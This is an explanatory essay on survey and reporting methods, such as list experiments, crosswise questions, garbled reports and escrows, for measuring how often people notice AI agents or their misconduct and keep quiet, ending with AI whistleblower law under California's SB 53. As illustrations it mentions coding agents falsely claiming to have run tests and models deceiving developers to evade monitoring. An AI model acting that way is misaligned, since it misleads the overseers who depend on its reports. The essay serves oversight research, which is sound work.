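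Researchers can also combine the two kinds of question. *Combining List Experiment and Direct Question Estimates of Sensitive Behavior Prevalence* (Aronow, Coppock and colleagues, 2013) accepts direct admissions as true and uses the lists only for people who deny the behaviour. If 10% of the discussion group say directly that they kept quiet about an AI, and the average counts of the other 90% differ by 0.11, the combined estimate is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.11, or about 20%. Blair and colleagues report that this has reduced the variance by 12% to 50%.

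The combined method assumes that nobody confesses falsely, which is risky if people like to claim that they knew all along. Aronow and colleagues offer a partial check. Among people who admit the behaviour directly, the average count should be exactly one higher for the long list than for the short list. A smaller difference suggests that some of them confessed falsely or left the statement out of their count.

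Whether an indirect question is worth using depends on how many people would lie if asked directly. According to *Errata On Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020)*, which corrects some of the original figures, a list experiment with 1,000 people has a smaller typical error than a direct question only if the direct question is off by more than 5.6 percentage points. With 2,000 people, the threshold is 3.9 points. If 20% of people kept quiet about an AI, about a fifth of them would have to deny it when asked directly to reach that lower threshold.

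Blair and colleagues argue that people distort their answers only when they have somebody in mind who could find out, who would prefer a different answer, and who could make them suffer for the wrong one. That somebody can be the respondent, who may not want to admit something even privately. Forum members who answer a university's survey under a pseudonym may have little to fear, and if so, the direct question is the better choice. Engineers answering their employer's survey about an agent they were supposed to supervise have more reason to worry.

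### Subtracting false suspicion

Indirect questions make it easier to admit a suspicion, but they don't help anyone notice an AI. A person who suspected nothing will count a statement about having suspected an AI as false in any format, while someone who wrongly suspected a human of being an AI and kept quiet will count it as true.

The researcher therefore still has to calculate the excess suspicion, using a comparison group that answers the same question in the same format. In a company, the statement might be "I thought the coding agent had claimed to run tests that it hadn't run, and I told nobody". The comparison group would be engineers whose agents had run the tests.

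Suppose the crosswise model gives 20% for people who met an AI and 8% for people who met only humans. The excess is 12 points. The errors of the two estimates don't cancel, because different people gave the answers. Instead their variances add up:

standard error of the excess = √(3.0² + 2.9²) ≈ 4.2 points

With 1,000 people in each group, the 95% interval runs from about 4 to 20 points. A pair of single-list experiments with 1,000 people per list would use 4,000 people and give a margin of ±12.4 points, so the interval would include zero.

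Subtraction is expensive because it adds a second source of error and also requires a second set of people. A study that splits a fixed number of people equally between the groups roughly doubles its standard error, compared with asking all of them about one group. To get back to the original precision, it needs about four times as many people:

| Method | People needed for ±3 points, one group | People needed for ±3 points, excess |
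|---|---|---|
| Direct question, everyone honest | 700 | 2,000 |
| Randomised response or crosswise, p = 0.75 | 3,900 | 15,000 |
| Double list | 8,500 | 34,000 |
| Single list | 17,000 | 68,000 |

(The lists assume a standard deviation of 1, which well-chosen statements can reduce.)

Blair and colleagues calculated that a single-list study with 2,000 people can reliably detect a difference between two groups only if it is larger than 20 percentage points. With 3,000 people, the difference still has to be about 18 points. On r/changemyview, where the share of posters who noticed an AI could have been anything from zero to well over half, a list experiment could have ruled out the highest figures but would have been little use for telling 5% from 10%.

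Because individual answers are hidden, a researcher also can't follow up with the people who suspected an AI to ask which participant it was, what gave it away or why they said nothing.

### Estimating the reporting rate from two statements

The statement "I thought one of the participants was an AI and told nobody" measures the share of people who were suspicious but stayed silent. To find the reporting rate, r, the researcher also needs the total share who were suspicious, which the shorter statement "I thought one of the participants was an AI" measures. Subtracting the first share from the second gives the share who suspected an AI and told someone.

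| Statement | Met an AI | Met only humans | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| I thought one of the participants was an AI | 25% | 9% | 16 points |
| I thought one of the participants was an AI and told nobody | 20% | 8% | 12 points |

If we treat the excess as the people who noticed, 12 of every 16 kept quiet:

r = 1 − 12/16 = 25%

Leaving out the comparison group would give 1 − 20/25, or 20%. That figure is too low because it includes false suspicions, and in this example only one in nine of those led to a report.

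Indirect answers make the estimate of r very imprecise. Suppose 1,000 people in each group answer both statements. The 95% interval for r would be about ±9 points if they answered directly and honestly, but roughly ±60 points with the crosswise model, which is compatible with almost any reporting rate. The interval is so wide because the crosswise model adds noise to each of the four percentages, and the formula then divides one small difference by another.

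Asking the same person about both statements also weakens the protection. In the group that met an AI, the chance that a person kept quiet rises from 20% to 43% after an incriminating answer to the longer statement, and to 67% after incriminating answers to both, even if each statement is paired with its own harmless fact. Giving the statements to different people avoids this but requires twice as many people.

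The researcher can get a much better estimate by using an indirect question only for the people who kept quiet, and counting the reports themselves. Suppose the moderators' records show that 5% of the people who met an AI reported one, as did 1% of those who met only humans. The excess is 4 points. Combined with the 12 points of silent suspicion, this gives:

r = 4 / (4 + 12) = 25%

The silent share could be from about 4 to 20 points, so r is between about 17% and 51%, ignoring the smaller error in the count of reports. This range is still wide, but it comes from one crosswise question and the same 2,000 people.

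The statement then has to match the records. Someone who told a friend but not the moderators would be missing from both figures, because they didn't report the AI and can't truthfully agree that they "told nobody". For this calculation, the statement should end "and did not report it to the moderators".

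## How accurate indirect questions are

Indirect questions give correct estimates only if people follow the instructions and answer honestly once they feel protected. Researchers can check the estimates when they know the truth from another source, such as an election result or a record of who cheated in a game. These checks have had mixed results, and the method that looked best in one did poorly in another.

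### A vote with a known result

In November 2011, Mississippi voters rejected a constitutional amendment declaring that life begins at conception, by 57.6% to 42.4%. A telephone poll the day before had found only 44% planning to vote against it, so many opponents had probably hidden their view. Rosenfeld, Imai and Shapiro (2016) used this vote to compare four survey methods in *An Empirical Validation Study of Popular Survey Methodologies for Sensitive Questions*. They surveyed 2,655 people who had voted in 19 counties where the "no" vote was 65.3%, unusually high for such Republican areas.

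Besides a direct question and a list experiment, the researchers tried a version of randomised response in which people tossed a coin in private and said "yes" if it came up heads or if they had voted "yes". They also tried an endorsement experiment, which didn't involve asking about the vote. Half of the people rated the state's governor, and the other half rated him after hearing that he had campaigned for the amendment. If the second group rated him lower, some of them probably opposed the amendment, and a statistical model uses the difference to estimate the percentage who did.

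| Method | Average error in the "no" vote | Typical size of error in one county |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | −24.9 points | 25.5 points |
| List experiment | −18.0 points | 19.5 points |
| Endorsement experiment | +2.8 points | 10.7 points |
| Randomised response | +1.5 points | 6.7 points |

Randomised response came very close, but the reason is unclear. Only someone who got tails and had not voted "yes" was supposed to say "no", so a "no" revealed the sensitive vote. An opponent who wanted to hide could have said "yes". Perhaps the coin persuaded people that the researchers cared about their privacy. Some of the "no" answers may also have been mistakes. In a practice round where everyone should have said "yes", about 8% said "no", and the same error rate in the real question would have raised the estimate by about 11 points. Rosenfeld and colleagues doubt that this explains their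 result, because counties with more mistakes in the practice round did not have higher estimates.

The list experiment missed most of the hidden opposition, partly because the sensitive statement seems to have changed how people counted the harmless ones. A statistical test showed signs of this.

### Checking individual answers

Comparing survey answers with an election result shows only whether the total is right. If some opponents deny their vote and an equal number of supporters mistakenly say they voted "no", the total will be right even if many answers are wrong. In *More is not always better*, Höglinger and Jann (2018) looked for both kinds of error among 6,152 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks.

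The workers played one of two dice games for a $2 bonus. In the first, they privately predicted a roll, saw the result and said whether they had been right. A sixth should have won by chance, but about 42% claimed the bonus, so about 25% must have cheated. In the second, they had to roll a six to win, and the software recorded the roll. Only about 5% cheated. Later in the survey, they answered a question about whether they had been honest, asked either directly or in one of three indirect formats.

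Asked directly, 10% of the cheats in the prediction game admitted it. The crosswise model, in which people say whether a sensitive and a harmless statement have the same answer, raised this to 28%. But it also made 10.7% of the honest players look like cheats. Its estimate of about 15% was the closest to the true 25%, and more than half of it came from people who had done nothing wrong:

0.25 × 28% + 0.75 × 10.7% ≈ 7% + 8% = 15%

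In the game with recorded rolls, the direct question gave the right total, and the crosswise model was about 8 points too high. The other two indirect formats, both versions of randomised response, created few false positives but got no more confessions than the direct question. One of them, a forced-response design like the one that had worked in Mississippi, gave a negative cheating rate among honest players because some of them refused to say "yes" when told to.

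About 70% of the cheaters in the recorded game confessed when asked directly, compared with 10% in the other game. Those in the recorded game may have been bolder, since they had cheated where they could be caught. But people also seem to be more truthful when they know somebody could check, as is often true for engineers whose AI agents leave logs.

Many earlier studies had no records to check answers against, so they assumed that the method that found more of an embarrassing behaviour was more accurate. That assumption is reasonable for direct questions. Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues (2025) reviewed studies that compared people's direct answers with records in *The Social Desirability Atlas*, and found that people deny undesirable behaviour far more often than they falsely confess to it. In one study of Ugandan businesses, 85% of tax evaders denied evading tax. But when a question is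 confusing, a higher figure can also result from more respondents answering by mistake that they did something.

### False positives from random answers

Höglinger and Diekmann (2017), in *Uncovering a Blind Spot in Sensitive Question Research*, found a simple way to detect such mistakes without records. They asked members of a German survey panel about two things that almost nobody there has experienced, receiving a donated organ and having Chagas disease, a mainly Latin American infection. When asked directly, none of 548 people reported a transplant and two of 547 reported the disease. The estimates from the crosswise model were 8% and 5%.

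People who answer at random would produce this pattern. Someone who picks one of the two crosswise answers by chance is, on average, counted as half a person with the sensitive trait. If a share γ of people do this and the true rate is π, the expected estimate is:

(1 − γ)π + γ/2

If 10% of people answer at random, the estimated rate will be 5% when the true rate is zero. This error shrinks as the true rate approaches 50%.

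| True share who suspected an AI and kept quiet | Estimate if 10% answer at random | Estimate if 20% answer at random |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 10% |
| 2% | 6.8% | 11.6% |
| 5% | 9.5% | 14% |
| 20% | 23% | 26% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |

Random answers matter most if few people noticed the AI, or if most who noticed reported it. Suppose 4% of a forum's members notice an AI and all of them tell the moderators. A crosswise survey with 10% random answers would still give an estimate of 5% for members who noticed but kept quiet. The reporting rate would then seem to be 4/(4 + 5), or 44%, instead of 100%, and a researcher would wrongly conclude that the forum's norms had stopped over half of those who noticed from reporting it.

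A comparison group removes most of this error, which exaggerates silence in a survey of one group. If the same share of people answer at random in the group that met an AI and the group that met only humans, both estimates contain the same γ/2, and subtracting one from the other cancels it. The difference is the true excess multiplied by (1 − γ), so the comparison slightly understates silence. In the earlier example, where 20% of one group and 8% of the other had silently suspected an AI, 10% random answers would reduce the excess from 12 points to 10.8.

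Carelessness causes false positives, but so do harmless questions whose answers don't match the expected rate. Wolter and Diekmann (2021), in *False Positives and the “More-Is-Better” Assumption in Sensitive Question Research*, asked German students and a Swiss panel about three rare medical histories, and the crosswise estimates ranged from 5% to 15%. In the Swiss survey, 58% of the crosswise group spent less than 30 seconds on the instructions, and those who rushed produced more false positives. Also, about 19.7% of mothers' birthdays should be between the 1st and the 6th of a month, but 27% of Swiss participants said their mother's was. With a true rate of zero, that difference alone would produce an estimate of (0.27 − 0.197)/(1 − 2 × 0.197), or 12%. When Wolter and Diekmann used the rates people reported instead of the expected ones, the false positives fell sharply.

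List experiments did better in the same surveys. Five of six estimates were statistically indistinguishable from zero, though the sixth was 9.6%. But Wolter and Diekmann mention a list experiment in which 12% of people in Singapore appeared to have been invited to dinner by the prime minister.

The crosswise model has defenders. If its high estimates came only from random answers, it should give lower figures than a direct question for an embarrassing trait that most people have, because random answers pull estimates towards 50%. Meisters, Hoffmann and Musch (2022), in *More than random responding*, set out to separate random answers from greater honesty. According to Sayed and colleagues, they varied both how common a trait was and whether people would want to claim it, and found that random answers had only a minor effect. Even a minor effect could matter, though, if the true share of people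 who notice AI agents without reporting them is only a few per cent.

### Correcting for random answers

To subtract the random answers, a researcher has to know how many there are. Asking participants whether they answered at random doesn't help much. Fewer than 5% of Wolter and Diekmann's Swiss participants admitted to clicking at random on any given question, and correcting for them hardly changed the results.

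Atsusaka and Stevenson instead add an anchor question, which has the same crosswise format but a sensitive statement whose true rate is known, usually zero. Their example is a statement about having bribed one's way to the front of the queue for a transplant. If the anchor gives an estimate of 5%, then γ is 10%. A main estimate of 23% then becomes:

π = (0.23 − 0.05) / (1 − 0.10) = 20%

This works under three assumptions. People who answer at random must choose each answer half the time, which researchers can arrange by shuffling the order of the answers. The share who answer at random must be the same for both questions, so the anchor should be about as sensitive and as hard to understand as the main statement. And asking one question must not change how people answer the other. In a study of AI agents, the anchor could be "I wrote to the moderators about an AI", since the moderators' records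 show how many people did. The known rate doesn't have to be zero, although zero gives a more precise result.

The anchor question also uses the crosswise format, so its estimate of γ, the share of people who answer at random, is noisy. With 1,000 people, an estimate of 10% has a 95% interval from about zero to 21%, and the correction raises the standard error of the main estimate from 3.0 to about 3.9 percentage points. Atsusaka and Stevenson also recalculated published crosswise results under different assumptions about γ. Many differed clearly from the direct-question results only if γ was below 20%. Estimates of γ in past surveys range from 12% to 30%.

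Sayed and colleagues measure γ more precisely, in surveys that asked elite athletes about doping. In their format, a number that each person memorises replaces the harmless fact. For one control question, they showed either all of the original numbers again or none, and paired this with a statement that should have been true of every athlete, "I am a licensed/accredited athlete", so they knew the right answer for each person. Half of all random answers will be right by luck, so γ is twice the share of wrong answers. With 1,000 people and a γ of 10%, the standard error is about 1.4 points, compared with 5.6 for an anchor.

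But the control statement isn't sensitive, so it misses anyone who answers at random only when a question makes them uncomfortable. It can also go wrong when people don't know the correct answer, as with some athletes who didn't know they had a licence because their sports association had arranged it.

Sayed and colleagues' other correction gives less weight to people who finish the survey unrealistically fast. In a study of AI agents, this could overstate how many people noticed the AI, because someone who rushes through a survey may also have skimmed the discussion and so be less likely to have noticed it. Dropping everyone who fails an attention check has the same problem.

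### When a direct question is more accurate

To weigh the bias of a direct question against the noise of an indirect one, researchers combine the two kinds of error:

total error = √(bias² + standard error²)

The choice then depends on how much people lie when asked directly. Blair and colleagues compared 264 list experiments with direct questions on the same topics. Where researchers expected people to hide something, the direct estimates were on average 3.5 percentage points lower than the list estimates, according to the corrected figures in *Errata On Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020), American Political Science Review 114(4)*. The gap was 8.4 points for selling one's vote. For attitudes towards gay men and lesbians, it was about 1 point, which could easily be chance.

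These gaps may be too small, because Blair and colleagues compared direct answers with list estimates rather than the truth. In Mississippi, the direct question was 25 points too low and the list was 18 points too low, so comparing the two would have shown a bias of only 7 points. False positives on lists would instead make the gaps too large.

Suppose 20% of people suspected an AI and kept quiet. The table gives the total error in percentage points for different amounts of lying and confusion.

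| Question | 1,000 people | 5,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, everyone honest | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| Direct, 3.5 points too low | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| Direct, 10 points too low | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Crosswise, 10% answer at random | 4.3 | 3.3 |
| Crosswise, corrected with an anchor | 3.9 | 1.7 |
| Double list, everyone honest | 4.5 | 2.0 |

With 1,000 people and an average amount of lying, the direct question is slightly more accurate than any indirect one. With 5,000 people, the corrected crosswise model and the double list have about half the direct question's error, because a larger sample reduces random error but not the bias from lying.

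The case for the direct question is stronger when a study needs a comparison group. Lying lowers the figures for both groups, so it affects the difference between them less than it affects a total, whereas the noise in the two indirect estimates adds up. With 1,000 people in each group and a true difference of 12 points between the groups, the crosswise model has a total error of about 4.4 points. A direct question has a larger error only if more than about a third of the people who silently suspected an AI deny it.

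### Whether people would hide a suspicion of AI

There are good reasons to think that far fewer than a third would. Forum rules against calling someone a bot don't forbid suspecting it, and reporting a suspicion in a confidential survey neither accuses anyone nor gives the researcher reason to be offended. Yan and colleagues' participants readily labelled teammates as AIs on a private form, even when those teammates were human. Online workers who use AI to complete studies may not be very embarrassed about it either, since Sehgal and colleagues found only slightly more AI use with a double list than with a direct question. That is weak evidence about suspicion, however, because the workers were describing their own behaviour rather than their beliefs about somebody else.

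On the other hand, people in experiments have reasons to hide what they know even from a friendly researcher. In the most successful experiment where a confederate gave the secret away, 48% of the students who had heard it still didn't clearly show that they knew, though they also had an informant to protect. The words "and told nobody" may also make the statement more sensitive. In a Kenyan survey that Blair and colleagues describe, people were about as willing to say directly that a politician had given them money as they were in a list experiment, but less willing to say directly that the money had influenced their vote. Similarly, someone may happily say they spotted an AI but be reluctant to admit that they let it carry on.

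Some people may also claim a suspicion they never had, while others hide a real one. If the two groups are the same size, direct and indirect questions will give the same total, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that everyone answered honestly.

A direct question is therefore easier to justify for pseudonymous forum members than for engineers answering their employer. But few companies have enough engineers for an indirect question. With 200 people, a crosswise estimate of 20% has a margin of error of about ±13 points even if everyone follows the instructions. A company that size would probably learn more by having an outsider collect the answers and withhold the names. Bursztyn and colleagues recommend matching the remedy to the motive for misreporting. Strong anonymity suits people who fear punishment, while people protecting their self-image may respond better to wording that makes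 the behaviour sound forgivable.

A pilot could settle the matter for a given group. The obvious design is to ask half of the people directly and half indirectly, then compare the totals, but this needs a huge sample. Blair and colleagues calculate that with 1,000 people, comparing a list with a direct question can reliably detect lying only if it shifts the answer by more than 16 percentage points, which is most of the 20% in the example.

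It is much cheaper to start with people who are known to believe a teammate is an AI. Researchers could have a confederate tell 400 people that a particular teammate is an AI, or have the AI reveal itself in the chat. Afterward, they would ask 200 of these people directly whether they had thought a teammate was an AI, and ask the other 200 using the crosswise model with a control question. Another 400 people with only human teammates would answer the same questions, and their answers would show how many false positives each format adds.

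If clearly fewer than a third of the informed people deny it when asked directly, the main study can use the direct question. If many deny it when asked directly but few do in the crosswise format, the indirect question justifies its larger sample. If many deny it in both, hiding individual answers doesn't help, and the researchers should change who asks or what people stand to lose. The pilot has to use the same kind of people and the same interviewer as the main study, since engineers may be franker with a university than with the head of engineering.

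## Reporting channels that make it safer to speak

A forum or company can make it safer to report an AI agent, for example by accepting anonymous messages. If more true reports then arrive about the same kind of case, some people must have been noticing agents and keeping quiet. A researcher who varies the reporting channel can therefore use the reports to learn about unreported suspicions, without asking anyone what they suspected.

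### Assigning people to channels at random

Suppose 6,000 people each spend a week in an online discussion, half of them with an AI and half with humans only. They then all receive a message explaining how to report a problem with the discussion. A random third of each half can report only in the public thread. Another third can send the moderators a flag that shows their username, and the rest can fill in an anonymous form. Nobody knew during the week which channel they would have, so the channel can't have affected what they noticed.

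| Channel | Reports from people who met an AI | Reports from people who met only humans | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public thread | 1% | 0.2% | 0.8 points |
| Flag with username | 5% | 1% | 4 points |
| Anonymous form | 14% | 4% | 10 points |

For any one channel, let r be the reporting rate and f the share of people who make a false report without having noticed an AI. The formula for correcting a suspicion probe applies here too, with r in place of the admission rate, a, and f in place of F. Rearranged, it becomes:

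excess = d × (r − f)

Because r can't be more than 100% and f can't be negative, the excess can't be larger than d. This is true of every channel, so the largest excess gives the best lower bound on the noticing rate. In the example, that bound is 10%, whereas the public thread alone would give a bound of only 0.8%.

The figures also put an upper bound on the reporting rate in the less safe channels. If at least 10% of people noticed, the 0.8 points in the public thread came from at most about 8% of those who noticed, so at least nine in ten of them would not speak up there.

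With 1,000 people in each group, the 10-point figure has a 95% margin of error of about 2.5 points. The largest of several noisy figures also tends to be too large, so the researcher should decide in advance which channel's figure to use as the bound.

If a safer channel brings in no more reports, some members may still have noticed the AI and said nothing. They may have stayed silent because they didn't mind the AI rather than because reporting it was risky.

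### When the bound fails

A reporting channel can change what people notice if they hear about it before the conversation ends. Suppose 10% of members would normally notice an AI, but a $50 reward announced on the first day makes them read more carefully, and 25% notice. An excess of 20 points is then a correct lower bound on noticing in a forum that offers rewards, but far too high for one that doesn't. Announcing the channel after the conversation avoids most of this problem, though it will still prompt some people to think back over what they read.

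A reward can also lead people to report things they don't believe. Suppose a correct accusation earns $10, a wrong one costs nothing, and filling in the form takes a dollar's worth of effort. By the threshold formula, accusing anyone who seems at least 10% likely to be an AI is then worth the effort. If people think that one account in ten is an AI and have a d′ of 1, they will accuse 69% of the AIs and 31% of the humans. The difference is 38 percentage points, but only about 4.5% of the people who met an AI think the account was more likely than not to be one.

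The subtraction can't remove those bets, because people make them more often about real AIs than about humans, but a penalty for wrong accusations can. With an $8 penalty, reporting is worthwhile only for someone who is at least 50% sure, so the excess again counts people who believe what they report.

People can also affect one another. If someone reports an AI through the anonymous form and the moderators remove the AI, members with the other channels may learn about it from the removal. Randomising whole discussions, so that everyone in a discussion has the same channel, prevents this but requires many more discussions.

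### Recording false complaints on purpose

An anonymous form hides the reporter's name but can't protect an employee whose answer the company must link to a team or a manager. Garbling protects that employee by making the record unreliable. In what economists call hard garbling, people answer a yes-or-no question, and the system records every "yes" as "yes" but changes a random share of the "no" answers to "yes".

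If t is the share of people who answer "yes" and q is the probability that the system changes a "no", the recorded share is:

recorded share = t + (1 − t) × q

Solving for t gives:

t = (recorded share − q) / (1 − q)

With q at 20% and a recorded share of 28%, t is 0.08/0.80, or 10%. Of every 100 people, 10 said "yes", and the system changed 18 of the other 90 answers to "yes".

A recorded "yes" therefore has only a 10/28, or 36%, chance of being a real complaint. The protection is strongest when few people complain, which is also when each complainant needs it most. If 1% of people actually answer "yes", fewer than 5% of the recorded complaints are real. If half do, 83% are real, but complainants then need less protection because many others have complained too.

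Garbling also makes silence less safe. If a person answers "no", there is still a one-in-five chance that the system will record a complaint, so a manager may suspect them even if they keep quiet. Both effects make an honest "yes" more attractive.

Randomised response offers the same kind of deniability, but only if people say "yes" when told to, and some refuse. If everyone without a complaint refuses, every remaining "yes" is a real complaint, and the people who make it have no deniability. Chassang and Zehnder (2024), in *Secure Survey Design in Organizations*, argue that randomised response is therefore no better in theory than a direct question, while hard garbling can do better. Their laboratory experiments confirmed that hard garbling outperforms direct questions. In their 2019 working paper of the same name, they add that players don't always behave as the theory predicts at first,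 but do once they can learn from other people's results. A coin toss might therefore work in a single survey, as it did in Mississippi, but fail in a company that repeats the question every month.

With hard garbling, people have to trust the system, because they can't check that it changes one "no" in five to "yes" or that nobody keeps the original answers.

The noise reduces precision less than it does in the crosswise model. With 1,000 people and a true share of 10%, the standard error is about 1.8 percentage points, compared with 2.9 for the crosswise model and 0.9 for an honest direct answer. Fixing the number of changed answers in advance, instead of leaving it to chance, lowers the standard error to about 1.1 points. But if a manager knows that the system forces exactly two complaints in a team of ten, a third complaint proves that at least one is real.

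### The garment factory experiment

Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, tested garbled reports at two factories of a large clothing manufacturer in Bangladesh. Interviewers phoned 2,245 workers outside working hours and asked whether their supervisor had threatened, physically harassed or sexually harassed them in the past year. The researchers randomly assigned workers to a direct question or a garbled report with q at 20%. They also varied whether the interviewer first chatted about family and hobbies, and whether she asked for the worker's team and supervisor. They analysed 2,143 interviews, after dropping one with an under-age worker and all those by an interviewer who hadn't followed the procedure for entering answers.

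The interviewer explained that the system would record at least one "yes" for every five workers, so nobody who said "yes" would be the only one. She still heard the real answers, but this garbling of the record protected workers from anyone who saw it later, such as a manager.

| Type of harassment | Reported to the company | Direct question | Garbled report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats | 3.7% | 8.7% | 13.5% |
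| Physical | 1.0% | 1.9% | 5.7% |
| Sexual | 1.9% | 2.8% | 7.7% |

The last two columns combine all the workers who got each format. To isolate the effect of garbling, the researchers used a control group that got a direct question and the questions about team and supervisor, but no extra chat. In that group, 9.9% reported threats, 1.5% physical harassment and 1.8% sexual harassment. Garbling raised these figures by 45%, 290% and 271%. The increases for physical and sexual harassment are so large in relative terms because few people reported them directly. Garbling added between 4 and 5 percentage points for each of the three types.

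Harassed workers usually know they have been harassed, so the differences between columns mostly reflect willingness to speak, with noticing playing little part. If all the garbled reports were true, at most 27% of workers who had been threatened, 17% of those physically harassed and 24% of those sexually harassed had complained through the company's own channels. The first column is weaker evidence than the others because it relies on workers in the direct-question groups saying they had also complained to the company.

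The experiment had no comparison group of workers who hadn't been harassed, so the researchers couldn't subtract false reports and checked for them in other ways. About 9% of the workers with garbled reports got at least one question about the system wrong. When the researchers changed all of those workers' answers to "no", garbling still raised reporting by 3.6 to 3.8 points for each type. They also checked whether workers were making false complaints to get a supervisor's job, but those with at least eight years of schooling, the factories' informal requirement for promotion, did not show consistently larger effects.

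It is harder to tell whether workers understood the garbling or just felt reassured. The explanation included a statement that it was safe to report an issue, which the control group didn't hear at that point. If general reassurance had made the difference, these workers should also have been franker when the interviewer asked everyone directly whether their supervisor had obstructed a request for leave, but they weren't. Boudreau and colleagues still say they can't settle the question, and suggest testing this by using the same words with a system that forces only one "yes" in 100. They have since registered a follow-up at several factories, *Hard garbling methods for monitoring harassment at scale*, which compares higher and lower garbling rates.

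A company could use the same system to ask engineers whether an AI agent had misled them that month. A recorded "yes" would contain no details and would probably be false, so it couldn't justify shutting down a model or disciplining anyone. It could justify checking that engineer's logs. If 10 of 100 engineers said "yes", the system would record 28 "yes" answers, and the safety team would check the logs of all 28 engineers. The 18 checks on engineers who hadn't said "yes" could still uncover misbehaviour that they had missed or chosen not to report.

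### When the response reveals the reporter

If a company investigates only when someone complains, an investigation reveals to the accused that someone complained. Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2019), in *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*, analyse this as a game in which the accused can threaten to retaliate. The more closely the company's actions follow the reports, the more effectively the accused can target threats, until nobody reports. The company therefore has to investigate some people nobody has accused, so that an investigation reveals little about who spoke.

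*Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing*, a 2014 working paper by Chassang and Padró i Miquel, recommends that a company first make its responses to complaints noisy enough that people are willing to complain, then increase enforcement without making the responses any more revealing. The garment factory experiment covers only the first step, since the managers received overall totals and took no action on individual complaints.

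Richter and Kusner (2026), in *Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers*, apply the idea to outside auditors of AI companies. If only three engineers knew about a problem and an auditor arrives the week after one of them reports it, the company has three suspects even if the auditor never reveals a name. Richter and Kusner measure this risk by δ, the most that one report can change the probability of any pattern of audits. If δ is 0.1 and a company thinks there is a 50% chance that a particular report exists, then after seeing the audits it can guess correctly whether the report exists at most 55% of the time. The limit applies to each report, so someone who files five is less protected, with a combined δ of 0.5.

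The simplest way to provide this protection is to pick the audit target at random most of the time and otherwise pick the team with the most reports. Richter and Kusner prove that this is barely better than ignoring the reports. With ten teams and a δ of 0.1, purely random audits miss the most-reported team 90% of the time, and this method misses it at least 80% of the time. Their alternative adds noise to the running count of reports about each team and audits the team with the highest noisy count. It did much better in their simulations, because a team with many more reports than the others stands out despite the noise.

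Strong protection makes reporting safer but less useful. If one report can raise the chance of an audit by no more than 10 percentage points, an engineer who is the only person to have seen a model misbehave can report it safely but probably to no effect. Someone who already expected a report to change nothing will be more inclined to stay silent. The garment factory system offered weaker protection but gave each report more influence. A "yes" raised the chance of a recorded complaint from 20% to 100%, which corresponds to a δ of 0.8.

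### Anonymity, escrow, amnesty and rewards

Other channels remove other reasons for silence.

| Channel | What it removes | Who will still stay silent |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous form | Punishment by whoever reads the report | One of the few people who could have known |
| Garbled report | Exposure through a leaked record | Someone who distrusts the system |
| Escrow | The risk of being the only accuser | Someone who expects no second report |
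| No-blame rule | Punishment for one's own part in the problem | Someone protecting a colleague whom the rule doesn't cover |
| Reward | Effort and indifference | Someone with more to lose than the reward |

In the garment factory experiment, making the survey more anonymous by leaving out the questions about team and supervisor did not significantly increase reports of any type of harassment. The anonymity was weak, though, since the workers knew that the interviewer had their phone number, which the company's personnel department had supplied.

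In 2012, Ian Ayres and Cait Unkovic proposed information escrows, in which a third party holds a complaint and passes it on only if somebody else files a matching one. If 20 people notice an AI in a forum and each has a 10% chance of depositing a complaint, there is a 61% chance that at least two will and the moderators will be told. With two witnesses, the chance is 1%. An AI agent that works for a single engineer may have only one witness, so a company's escrow would have to match complaints about the same model or the same kind of misbehaviour. Unmatched complaints are useful to a researcher because they count people who noticed something but were willing to report it only if someone else did too.

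Boudreau and colleagues doubt that escrow would have helped in the factories, because where one surveyed worker on a team had reported sexual harassment, the chance that another had was only 8%. But the survey covered only about seven workers per team, and the average team had 53. If 7.7% of workers suffered sexual harassment, a typical team would have about four victims, most of whom the survey would have missed. Escrow might therefore work better than the 8% suggests.

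Aviation has the best-known no-blame system. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential accounts of errors and near misses from American pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics, and removed their names before sharing the lessons. The regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it to NASA within ten days, but not for accidents or crimes. NASA has received well over a million reports, which shows that people will describe their own mistakes under these terms, but not what share of their mistakes they report. Pilots also have an extra reason to report a violation if they think the regulator already knows about it. A similar rule could make it easier for engineers to report a problem with an agent when they would have to admit that they gave it too many permissions or approved its work without reading it.

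Some of the best evidence on rewards comes from corporate fraud. In a 2010 study of large American companies, Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales found that employees had exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare, where whistleblowers can often claim a share of the money that the government recovers, and 14% in other industries. The industries differ in other ways, so the reward may not explain the whole gap. Fraud also leaves documents that a court can check before anyone gets paid. A forum that paid for correct accusations of AI use would first have to know which accounts were AIs.

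### The law in late 2026

Legal protection reduces what people risk by making a correct report, but it doesn't hide who they are. That risk can be large. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, risked losing nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

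The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) has, since January 2026, prohibited some kinds of retaliation by companies that train very large AI models, using more than 10^26 computing operations. Its special protection is for "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies.

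A covered employee can report to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated the act or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model helping to create a weapon of mass destruction, committing certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evading human control.

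Most of the misbehaviour that engineers see falls well short of that. The California Legislature's definition of a critical safety incident includes deception only if the model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, does so outside a test designed to provoke it, and in doing so demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury.

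| What a covered employee reports | Does SB 53 prohibit retaliation? |
|---|---|
| A coding agent claimed to have run tests that it hadn't run | Not for that alone |
| A model deceived its developer in a test designed to provoke deception | Only if the result points to a specific and substantial catastrophic danger |
| A model evaded monitoring during ordinary work and materially increased catastrophic risk | Probably, as evidence of such a danger |
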